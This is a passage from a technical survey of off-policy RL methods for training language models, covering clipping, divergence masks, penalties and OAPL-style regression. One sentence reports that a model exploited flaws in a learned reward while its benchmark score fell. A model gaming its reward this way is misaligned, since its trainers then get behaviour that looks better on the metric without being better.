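Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, whereas trust-region theory limits how much probability moves. Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tokens. The first token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Clipping removes its gradient because the ratio is 100, although the probability has risen by less than one percentage point. The second token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, just inside the lower limit, so clipping leaves the gradient in place, although this change moves 19 times as much probability.

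Low-probability tokens are sampled often enough for this to matter. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Rounding makes the problem worse. Qi and colleagues measured volatile ratios for rare tokens even when the trainer and the inference engine had identical weights, so clipping can block a token's update before training has changed the weights.

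Qi and colleagues report that the most frequently clipped tokens in one of their runs included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", as well as "the" and the comma. They conclude that clipping interferes with reasoning, but without each token's overall frequency, the lists don't show that clipping singles out reasoning words.

*Clip-Higher*, a part of DAPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before it loses its gradient, which is still a small increase. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *BandPO* that a token would need an upper limit of about 6 to rise from 0.08 to 0.48. A limit that high would not suit every token, because a token at 0.8 can never exceed a ratio of 1.25 and so would have no effective upper limit.

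In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that loosening only the lower limit reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy and made its entropy decline faster. Raising the upper limit instead improved accuracy and counteracted the decline in entropy.

In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qi and colleagues removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under μ. When they removed only the lower limit, the model learned faster at first, but its reward later dropped as entropy collapsed. When they removed only the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster. Removing both made learning fast and stable. The two studies disagree about how much the upper limit matters, but in both, loosening the lower limit alone eventually hurt training.

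### Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization

Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps the one-sided logic of clipping but replaces the test on the ratio with a test on the divergence $D_t$ between μ and π at that position. Each token contributes $M_t\,\rho_t A_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$ to the gradient, with the mask

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t>0,\ \rho_t>1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 0 & \text{if } A_t<0,\ \rho_t<1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

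Using |ρ − 1| for $D_t$ would make this ordinary clipping. The limit always allows an update that moves a token's probability back towards its value under μ.

The exact divergence takes too much memory, so DPPO approximates it. The *binary* approximation looks only at the sampled token and treats all the others as one. Writing $\mu_t$ and $\pi_t$ for the sampled token's two probabilities, it gives

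$$D^{\mathrm{TV}}_t=|\mu_t-\pi_t|,\qquad D^{\mathrm{KL}}_t=\mu_t\log\frac{\mu_t}{\pi_t}+(1-\mu_t)\log\frac{1-\mu_t}{1-\pi_t}$$

The *top-K* approximation tracks the K most likely tokens under μ and the sampled token, and combines the rest into "other".

In the earlier three-token example, μ gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and π gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The true TV is 0.2. The binary version gives 0.1 if the sampled token is "yes" or "no", and 0.2 if it is "maybe". Top-K with K = 1 gives the exact value when the sampled token is "yes", because it tracks "yes" and "no" separately and leaves only "maybe" in "other".

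Both approximations combine tokens, so they miss any probability that moves between the combined tokens and can never exceed the true divergence. The mask therefore allows some updates where the true divergence is above δ. With K = 20 the error is small, because the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9% after 100 steps. The binary version is less precise but trained a 30-billion-parameter model about as well, and it needs only the log-probability that the engine already records.

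The next table applies each rule to the two tokens from the published example. The first has a positive advantage and the second a negative one.

| Change | Clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | Binary TV, δ = 0.15 | Binary TV, δ = 0.2 | Binary KL, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | Blocks | Passes (0.0099) | Passes (0.0099) | Passes (0.009) |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | Passes | Blocks (0.19) | Passes (0.19) | Blocks (0.18) |

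Qi and colleagues set δ = 0.2 in most of their large runs with the TV mask, which allows the same drop in probability that they use to criticise clipping. Clipping lets a token lose up to a fifth of its probability, which is never more than 0.2, so the TV mask is never stricter than clipping on decreases. Its advantage in those runs must come almost entirely from allowing updates that clipping would block. The KL mask does restrain near-certain tokens: it stops a token with probability 0.99 from falling below about 0.92, whereas clipping lets it fall to 0.79.

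### Which updates cause collapse

To study stability, Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 1,460 solvable MATH problems that Qi, Liu and colleagues had used to compare number formats. Each batch had 64 problems with eight answers each, and they made four updates per batch in BF16 to make rounding problems easier to see.

**A limit was necessary even at tiny learning rates.** Learning rates in this field are often around one millionth, but the gap between the trainer's and the engine's probabilities still kept growing when the trainer used plain token ratios, or CISPO with a cap of 3, and the reward eventually collapsed. With DPPO, the gap stayed small and the reward became nearly perfect. This result does not hold for every model. Yao and colleagues trained without a limit in six settings, and performance dropped in only three.

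**The limit has to be measured from the sampler's policy.** Many trainers measure it from the recomputed π_old instead. Training collapsed with a clipping method that did this, and with DPPO with KL when Qi and colleagues switched it to π_old. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities also avoids the extra forward pass that π_old requires. Zhong and colleagues trained stably with π_old, but they also rejected answers with a large software gap, so one of their limits was still measured from the sampler's policy.

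**At most 0.5% of updates caused the instability.** Qi and colleagues took the unstable run with plain token ratios and blocked updates only from tokens with negative advantage whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from its value under μ. This kept training stable. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not, and neither did measuring the 0.5 fall from π_old. They suggest that heavily penalising a token the model considers likely damages what it already knows. The experiment supports limiting such updates but doesn't favour DPPO over clipping. A token that has lost 0.5 of probability has a ratio of at most 0.5, so clipping at a ratio of 0.8 blocks it too, provided that μ is the denominator.

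**Truncation made training less stable.** Capping the ratio at 3 made training collapse sooner, both with plain token ratios and with clipping measured from π_old. Qi and colleagues think the cap mostly shrinks the gradients of rare tokens, which have the most variable ratios. In the earlier study by Qi, Liu and colleagues, GRPO reached a higher peak with a truncated correction for the software gap than without one. The two results are compatible if a truncated weight is better than none but worse than an exact one. Qi and colleagues capped ratios at 5 by default in their larger experiments, including those with DPPO, so a loose cap can evidently work alongside a mask.

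### Results with larger models

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using Clip-Higher, in five configurations with 8 or 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and reached a higher final score in all five. CISPO collapsed on the mixture-of-experts base model, and GRPO collapsed on a version already trained to reason. Routing replay makes the trainer use the same experts as the inference engine, and DPPO did better without it than the other methods did with it. The trainer made four or eight updates per batch, so these runs provide little evidence about data that is dozens of updates old.

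DPPO also helped when a second model judged open-ended answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose from 59.4% to 80.9% after training with DPPO and to 77.1% after GRPO.

### BandPO

Li, Wang and colleagues start from a trust region of radius δ and calculate the lowest and highest ratio that any policy inside it could give the sampled token. They then clip at those values. The extreme policies keep the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged, so finding the limits means solving an equation in one unknown. For a token with probability $p$ under the old policy, the limits are

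$$1\pm\frac{\delta}{p}\ \ \text{(TV)},\qquad 1\pm\sqrt{\frac{\delta(1-p)}{p}}\ \ \text{(Pearson }\chi^2)$$

For KL, the trainer has to find the limits numerically or look them up in a table.

The TV limits are the same as those of DPPO's binary TV mask, since |ρ − 1| > δ/$p$ means |π − μ| > δ. The KL(μ‖π) limits also match those of the binary KL mask. Like that mask, the rule cannot guarantee that the whole distribution is inside the trust region, because the other tokens' probabilities may have changed more than the sampled token's did.

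Because the rules are so similar, these experiments, run by a different group, also test DPPO's boundary. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with a KL radius of 0.05.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
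| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

BandPO did best on all four models. It led Clip-Higher by about one point on two of them, but Li, Wang and colleagues don't report the spread across their three runs of each experiment. GRPO's score on the smallest model is low partly because its runs collapsed at around step 340.

BandPO limits updates to common tokens more strictly than Clip-Higher does. When Li, Wang and colleagues loosened only that limit, average accuracy fell for all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This suggests that limiting common tokens helps somewhat, in addition to loosening the limit on rare ones.

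### Limits that adapt to the batch

A fixed threshold applies equally to a nearly fresh batch and a very old one. M2PO, as Li, Zhou and Lan describe it, instead bounds the *second moment* of the importance weights, which is the average of their squares and grows when a few weights are very large. The method masks tokens until the remaining tokens meet the bound.

Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 tokens, two have a ratio of 10, eight have a ratio of 1.5, and the rest have a ratio of 1. The two largest ratios account for most of the spread, so M2PO may need to remove only those two tokens, while ordinary clipping would block all ten if their advantages were positive. This difference matters most for old data. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, M2PO barely beat GRPO on nearly fresh data but did far better at lags of 32 updates or more.

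Xi and colleagues' balanced clipping (unrelated to Wan and colleagues' BAPO) adjusts the clipping limits to balance positive and negative advantages. For each update, it starts with a lower limit of 0.6 and an upper limit of 1.2. It then raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05, to at most 3.0, and the lower limit in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9, stopping once tokens with positive advantage supply 40% of the loss. Raising the upper limit admits more of these tokens, and raising the lower limit blocks more tokens with negative advantage.

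Xi and colleagues found that negative advantages otherwise dominate the loss, which they attribute to most answers being wrong early in training and to difficult questions producing longer answers. The second reason is more convincing because a group's advantages sum to zero, so a larger number of wrong answers cannot by itself make the negative advantages dominate. Longer wrong answers can, if the loss is summed over tokens.

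They also explain why clipping reduces entropy. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y_t),\,A_tX_t\big)$$

where $X_t$ is 1 for a token that keeps its gradient and 0 for a clipped one. Raising a common token or lowering a rare one makes the distribution sharper, and the opposite changes flatten it. The upper limit blocks many increases of rare tokens, which would have raised entropy. The lower limit has the opposite effect, but Li, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the upper limit's effect is stronger when the two limits are symmetric.

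With balanced clipping, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, compared with 64.2% with GRPO and 62.9% before reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 83.5%, compared with 81.7% with GRPO and 81.3% before reinforcement learning. Balanced clipping also beat GRPO and Clip-Higher at several levels of staleness. Its 40% target was not carefully tuned, so other values may work better.

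The staleness-adaptive trust region (SAT) of Yang, Shi and colleagues tightens the clipping limit for the tokens that have drifted most. In each batch, it finds the value $q$ that 90% of tokens' |log ρ| do not exceed. For tokens above $q$, it replaces the usual distance ε between 1 and the limit with

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(|\log\rho|/q)^2}$$

but only on the side to which the ratio has already moved. If $q$ is 0.02 and ε is 0.2, a token with a log-ratio of 0.03 has an upper limit of about 1.06 and still passes. At a log-ratio of 0.05 the limit falls to about 1.03, below the token's ratio of 1.05, so the token loses its gradient if its advantage is positive. The effective limit in such a batch is about 1.04 instead of 1.2.

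Yang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, sending new weights to the sampler after every update (lag 1) or after every eighth update (lag 8). The table gives each run's best AIME 2024 score.

| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3% | 30.2%, then collapse |
| GSPO | 32.3% | 31.5%, then collapse |
| DPPO | 34.0% | 32.7% |
| SAT with GRPO | 32.7% | 32.1% |
| SAT with GSPO | 34.2% | 32.7% |
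| GSPO with routing replay | 34.0% | 33.1% |
| SAT with GSPO and routing replay | 35.8% | 34.8% |

SAT's gains are small for a test of this size. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the model attempted each eight times, so a 1.8-point lead is about four more correct answers out of 240. GRPO and GSPO collapsed at lag 8, which is stronger evidence for changing the limit, although several other remedies also avoided collapse.

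SAT is hard to reconcile with DPPO's reasoning. Large ratios occur mostly on rare tokens, so SAT tightens the limit where DPPO loosens it. Because $q$ is relative to the batch, SAT also tightens the limit for some tokens in almost every batch, even a nearly fresh one. When applied to single tokens, SAT scored below DPPO at both lags. SAT's best results came with GSPO, where the ratio is an average over the whole answer, so one rare token has little influence.

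### Dropping old wrong answers

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds a mask on whole answers to GRPO's token clipping. It drops an answer if the advantage is negative and

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\mu(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}>\delta$$

where μ is the probability that the inference engine returned. The test therefore covers both lag and software differences. The report explains that a model benefits most from its own mistakes, whereas mistakes that it would no longer make can mislead it.

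The left side is the negative logarithm of GSPO's geometric mean, so the mask has the same effect on wrong answers as GSPO's lower limit. Both let long answers drift much further than short ones.

The report says the mask improved stability in some otherwise unstable runs, but gives no threshold or comparison. The main support for the mask comes from Qi and colleagues, who also traced collapse to negative advantages, and Xi and colleagues, who improved results by limiting the influence of those advantages.

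### Penalties and the case against KL

Clipping and masks remove a gradient but do not pull a token back once it has moved too far. Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's mask with a penalty, in a method called Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). For each token, the objective is

$$\rho_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu_t(\rho_t-1)^2$$

The penalty multiplies the token's usual gradient by 1 − |π − μ|/δ when the update pushes π away from μ, and by 1 + |π − μ|/δ when it moves π back toward μ. With δ at 0.15, a token with positive advantage whose probability has risen by 0.05 keeps two thirds of its gradient. After a rise of 0.15 the gradient is zero, and after a rise of 0.20 it reverses, with a third of its usual strength.

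DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings, which included models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and 8-bit training. Applying the penalty only outside DPPO's boundary worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from pulling back tokens that have crossed it. Two of the three lead authors also worked on DPPO, so they are unlikely to have neglected it in the comparison.

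Anyone reproducing the method should check the scale of δ. The paper reports δ = 12.5, but |π − μ| never exceeds 1, so at that value the formula would change a gradient by at most 8% and never reverse it. The setting makes more sense if 12.5 is the penalty coefficient 1/(2δ), which would make δ 0.04.

A KL penalty is the older way to restrain a policy, and the usual objection is that it slows learning. The evidence depends on which two policies the KL compares. Yao and colleagues tested penalties on the KL between μ and π, which did worse than DRPO in every setting. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DRPO did better across a range of penalty strengths.

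The sampled KL is −log ρ, so reducing it always raises the probability of the sampled token. For a token with positive advantage, the penalty therefore reinforces the update it should restrain. It pulls π back towards μ only when averaged over many samples. A more stable estimate, ρ − 1 − log ρ, avoids that problem but still depends on the ratio. These results are evidence against KL as the measure of distance, but not against penalties in general, since DRPO is itself a penalty and often learned faster than DPPO's mask.

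*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses a penalty, in this case on the variance of the ratios. It reports that training was stable with replay buffers of 2, 4 and 8, and that the ratios did not become extreme as the data aged. Yao and colleagues object that a rare token can still receive an unlimited weight under this penalty.

GRPO's original KL penalty, which is measured relative to a fixed reference model, can prevent a model from learning to solve hard problems, however long it trains, if the penalty's strength β is too high. Suppose the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL over the whole answer, and the reward is 1 or 0. The best possible policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the best policy solves it 96% of the time with β at 0.1, but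 only 13% of the time with β at 0.2.

This fits the finding in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that a weak penalty or none could improve results in mathematics, while other domains benefited from different strengths. The penalty is most justified when a learned model supplies the reward. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with open-ended answers, the learned reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the AlpacaEval score fell, a sign that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward. DPPO cannot prevent this, because μ moves along with the model.

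The way trainers estimate KL penalties may cause some of the trouble with them. The common estimate for the reference KL is $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)-1$. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference model and 0.001 under π, the gradient of this estimate pushes the token's probability up with a strength of 99. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies the estimate by ρ before differentiating, which makes the gradient unbiased for old data. In the same example with ρ at 1, the strength drops to 4.6.

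For problems whose answers can be checked automatically, the evidence favours a mask or a DRPO-style penalty relative to μ, with little or no reference KL. With a learned reward, a reference KL is also worth testing.

### Picking a threshold

A binary TV mask at 0.15 or a binary KL mask at 0.05 is a reasonable starting point, using the sampler's recorded probabilities as μ. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Qi and colleagues got similar results with TV thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 and KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15, while GRPO's results were more sensitive to its upper limit. In BandPO, a KL radius of 0.05 beat 0.03 and 0.10 by about 1.6 points on a 3B model and 0.9 to 1.4 points on a 7B model.

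These values assume that the training and generation software compute nearly the same token probabilities from the same weights. When Yao and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for both training and generation, the best TV threshold for DPPO rose from 0.15 to 0.6. Before the first update, an engineer can measure the difference by using the training software to score a batch with the weights that generated it. If the difference already exceeds δ for many tokens, it will trigger the mask by itself, so the engineer has to reduce it or raise δ.

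After that, a few logs help to show whether the limit is right.

| Log | Limit too tight | Limit too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tokens, by probability and sign of advantage | Many are rare tokens with positive advantage | Few, while the gap between π and μ grows |
| Average \|π − μ\| | Low and flat while the reward rises slowly | Keeps rising |
| Tokens with negative advantage that lost over 0.5 of probability | Almost none | A growing share, even if below 0.5% |
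| Training reward | Steady but slow | Increasingly erratic |

The total share of blocked tokens is a poor guide to setting the limit. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments, BandPO and ordinary clipping blocked about the same share, but entropy ended at 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with clipping. The methods differed in which tokens they blocked. Under ordinary clipping, about 20% of the blocked updates, and up to 60% in the first 50 steps, would have raised the probability of tokens that were below 0.2. BandPO blocked almost no updates of this kind.

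Falling entropy has two possible causes that call for opposite changes. The upper limit is too tight if the trainer is blocking many increases in the probability of rare tokens, and the lower limit is too loose if the trainer is allowing many decreases.

The gap between π and μ is more useful for tracking a single run over time than for comparing runs. In one run at lag 8, Yang, Shi and colleagues saw the average difference in log-probability spike above 0.03 and accuracy fall from about 34% to 14%. But the GRPO run that collapsed at lag 8 had a final average difference of only 0.011, half that of a GRPO run with routing replay for which they report no collapse.

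A threshold that suits one lag may not suit another. With very old data, a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 can block too much of the useful signal, and Tian and colleagues recovered fast early learning by widening the interval to between 0 and 5. These checks are therefore worth repeating when the lag or the number format changes.

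## Training on old data without importance weights

Importance weights and trust regions are both ways to use old answers in place of answers from the current policy π. A different approach defines a target policy as an improvement on the behaviour policy μ, then trains π to match that target on answers generated by μ. These answers are used only to measure where π differs from the target, so they don't need reweighting. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) call their version Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL).

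### A target built from the old policy

For a single prompt, OAPL starts from the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

The *temperature* β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike GRPO's original KL penalty, this one is computed relative to the policy that generated the data, which changes at every synchronization.

The best policy has a closed form. Let $Z$ be the average of $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ under μ, and define

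$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\mu(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. With $V=\beta\log Z$, the optimal policy therefore satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}=R(y)-V$$

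This holds for every answer, whichever policy wrote it. OAPL turns it into a squared loss over a group of $G$ answers from μ:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}-(R_i-\hat V)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{R_j/\beta}\Big)$$

Each answer changes the parameters in proportion to $(A_i-\beta\log w_i)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$, where $A_i=R_i-\hat V$ and $w_i$ is the sequence weight π/μ. Right after a synchronization, $w_i$ is about 1, so this is an ordinary policy gradient. As π approaches the target for an answer, the update shrinks to zero, and it reverses if π passes the target.

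The sequence weight appears only inside a logarithm, so it cannot multiply a gradient by thousands.

### One correct answer in four

The temperature also determines the baseline $\hat V$. The table shows the effect for a group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, with the group mean for comparison. The fourth row gives the wrong answers' share of the summed absolute advantages.

| | Group mean | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
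|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Advantage of the correct answer | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.86 |
| Wrong answers' share | 50% | 63% | 95% |

At temperature 1, the target makes the correct answer 1.9 times as likely as under μ and each wrong answer 0.7 times as likely. At 0.1, it makes the correct answer four times as likely and nearly eliminates the wrong ones. The lower temperature requires a much larger change, and most of the push comes from penalizing wrong answers.

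Ritter and colleagues used two temperatures instead of one, 1 for the baseline and 0.001 for the loss. The derivation does not justify this, but a small β in the loss helps in practice with long answers. In the earlier example of a quantized sampler, a 400-token answer accumulated a gap of 8 nats, which shrank its importance weight to about 1/3,000. In the regression, the same gap changes the advantage by 8β. This is much larger than a reward of 1 when β = 1, but only 0.008 when β = 0.001. With β this small, OAPL behaves much like an unweighted policy gradient with a weak pull towards μ.

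### Mathematics and code

For competition mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with OAPL, synchronizing every 50 updates. They compared it with GRPO, which used data at most one iteration old and an importance-sampling correction for the software gap. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts at each problem. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL, and OAPL training remained stable when they synchronized only every 100 updates.

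The setup of the comparison somewhat favours OAPL. Ritter and colleagues tried four combinations of temperatures for OAPL but report no similar search for GRPO, which used the ordinary clipping limit of 0.2. The main scores average each run's best accuracy, so they do not reflect any later decline. They also did not test the stronger limits and weights that other groups have developed for old data.

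The code experiment used much older data. Ritter and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and generated eight answers to every prompt in the training set of DeepCoder, a public coding model trained with a modified GRPO. They dropped prompts for which no answer was correct and trained for one pass, about 400 updates, without synchronizing. They then generated new answers to 4,000 prompts and trained on those for four passes.

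The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench problems at every number of attempts tested. Training it took about 200,000 generated answers, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early answers count as half. The claim of equal accuracy is weaker because Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, compared against their own lower measurement, and reported the best of four OAPL checkpoints. The reduction in generated answers is large enough to matter even if OAPL is slightly less accurate.

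*KARL* (2026) uses OAPL to train agents that search for and combine information, starting from GLM 4.5 Air. One round of training on a large fixed dataset made the model noticeably better, and the developers then used the improved model to generate a new dataset and trained again. They can also reuse a fixed dataset across several training runs to search for good settings, whereas on-policy training has to generate new answers for every setting.

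### Why OAPL empties its buffer

OAPL deletes all stored answers whenever it copies new weights to the inference engine. Its buffer therefore contains answers from only one policy, so every baseline and target refers to the same μ. The buffer of Yoo and colleagues, by contrast, mixes answers from different policies. OAPL can still reuse answers between synchronizations, as it does in the four passes of the code experiment.

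Keeping older answers would create conflicting targets. Suppose a correct answer had a probability of 0.1 under one version of the model and 0.3 under the next, and the loss sets the target at twice the recorded probability. The target is then 0.2 for the older record and 0.6 for the newer one. If π now assigns the answer a probability of 0.3, training on the older record lowers it, although the answer is correct. Storing the right probability for each version does not remove this conflict, so using this loss with a longer-lived buffer requires a strict age limit.

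### The target that the loss really has

The derivation assumes that π can meet every target at once. But probabilities must sum to one, and the targets are consistent with this only if $e^{A/\beta}$ averages exactly 1 under μ. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, work out where the loss leads when it does not. The best ratio $w=\pi/\mu$ for each answer then satisfies

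$$\log w+\lambda w=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

where the multiplier λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. (The paper writes it as $\tau_s$.) The solution uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of $ze^z$, so the result is a *Lambert-tempered* policy.

If the average of $e^{A/\beta}$ is above 1, the target probabilities sum to more than 1, and λ is positive. Lowering a large ratio by 1% frees more probability than lowering a small one by 1%, so the ratios that minimize the loss fall furthest below the largest targets. With λ at 1 and $A/\beta$ at 5, for example, the ratio is about 3.7 instead of $e^5$, or about 148. Sakhi and colleagues call this *pessimism*, because the policy does not shift fully toward the answers that look best in a limited sample.

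If the average is 1, λ is zero and the loss trains the policy toward π*. If the average is below 1, λ is negative and the policy raises the probability of good answers even more than π* does. Small errors in the advantage can then also cause large changes in the target.

Adding a constant to every advantage therefore changes the policy that training converges to. With on-policy data, it would affect only the noise in the gradient estimates. The next table shows the success rate of the policy that minimizes the loss, assuming that μ answers a problem correctly 25% of the time.

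| Baseline | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact $V$ | 48% | 99.99% |
| Mean reward | 45% | 95% |
| Mean reward minus β | 35% | 88% |

The trainer cannot use the exact $V$, because it estimates the baseline from a small group that includes the answer itself. For groups of four at β = 0.1, the average advantage across groups is about 0.09 for a correct answer and −0.51 for a wrong one. The average of $e^{A/\beta}$ is 0.63, so λ is negative. Sakhi and colleagues prove that λ is always negative with finite groups, except in trivial cases such as identical rewards.

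This explains why OAPL's settings differ from its derivation. A high baseline temperature moves $\hat V$ close to the group mean, so the advantages average about zero. Dividing them by a much smaller β in the loss makes $e^{A/\beta}$ average far above 1, which gives a positive λ. Ritter and colleagues call the baseline temperature $\beta_1$ and the loss temperature $\beta_2$, while Sakhi and colleagues swap the labels.

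### The shifted mean

Sakhi and colleagues replace the two temperatures with a simpler rule:

$$A_i=R_i-\bar R+\beta$$

where $\bar R$ is the group mean. These advantages average β, so $A/\beta$ averages 1. With λ at 1, each ratio would be $W(e^{A/\beta})$, which is a convex function of $A/\beta$. Its average is therefore at least its value at 1, which is $W(e)=1$. The ratios would sum to too much probability or exactly enough, and a larger λ reduces them, so λ must be at least 1.

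The rule was tested by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in groups of four, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. At a lag of 32 updates, the shifted mean was stable with β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL's entropy collapsed and its accuracy fell at small values of β. At lags of 32, 128 and 256, the shifted mean reached higher accuracy than OAPL, whose entropy either fell or grew unstably.

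But these tests ran OAPL with a single temperature, as in the derivation, while Ritter and colleagues used two. The difference is large for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 at β = 0.001.

| Rule | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OAPL, one temperature | 0.0014 | −0.9986 |
| OAPL, baseline temperature 1 | 0.643 | −0.357 |
| Shifted mean | 0.751 | −0.249 |

With one temperature, training penalizes failures but barely reinforces successes, which could explain the collapse without the Lambert function. The shift is only 0.001 here, so nearly all of the difference comes from using the group mean. The experiments support the shifted mean over the baseline in the derivation, but they don't show that it beats OAPL as published, although it has one fewer setting to tune.

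Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study a baseline that adjusts itself during training. For each answer, they compute $R-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reward minus the answer's share of the KL penalty, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The baseline is the group mean of these values. At the best policy, the value is the same for every answer, so all the advantages are zero and training stops. Cao, Yuan and Xie prove that, for policy-gradient updates with one weight per answer, only the exact sequence weight or a KL penalty with the correct baseline can make the best policy a stopping point.

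The resulting update minimizes the variance of the adjusted reward within each group. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proposed AGRO, a regression method of this family that predates OAPL. In its tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, the off-policy form of AGRO performed about as well as a regularized policy gradient. Both used fresh answers, so the comparison does not test training on old data.

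### Lowering the baseline

A trainer can also drop the squared loss and use the plain policy gradient on old answers, with a suitable baseline. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting a baseline $c$ from the rewards adds $-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ to the loss. This term pulls π towards μ when $c$ is negative and pushes it away when $c$ is positive. Lowering the baseline therefore has the same effect as adding some imitation of the old answers, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* also shows.

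Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use this effect by setting the baseline slightly below μ's mean reward, so that successes change π more and failures change it less. They reason that π has less to learn from another policy's failures, since it might never make those mistakes.

They also calculate where training ends if the probability of each answer can change freely. For a baseline $V$ below the mean reward $J(\mu)$, the final policy is

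$$\pi(y)=\frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(R(y)-V)-k,\ 0\big)}{J(\mu)-V}$$

where $k$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose μ gives one correct answer a probability of 0.15, another correct answer 0.10, and a wrong answer 0.75. The mean reward is 0.25.

| Baseline | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% |

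The policy solves this problem perfectly in every row, but higher baselines leave less variety in its answers. Once the baseline reaches the mean, the policy normally keeps only one answer. A language model that loses variety this way can fail on other problems, and later rounds of training have fewer alternatives to choose from. A very low baseline avoids this loss of variety but makes learning slow.

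Language models showed a similar threshold. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with rewards of 1 and −1, updating μ every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group mean as the baseline collapsed, but lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable. Below the mean, higher baselines tended to give better accuracy, so the best setting was close to the point of collapse. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues also used this method in their replay-buffer experiments.

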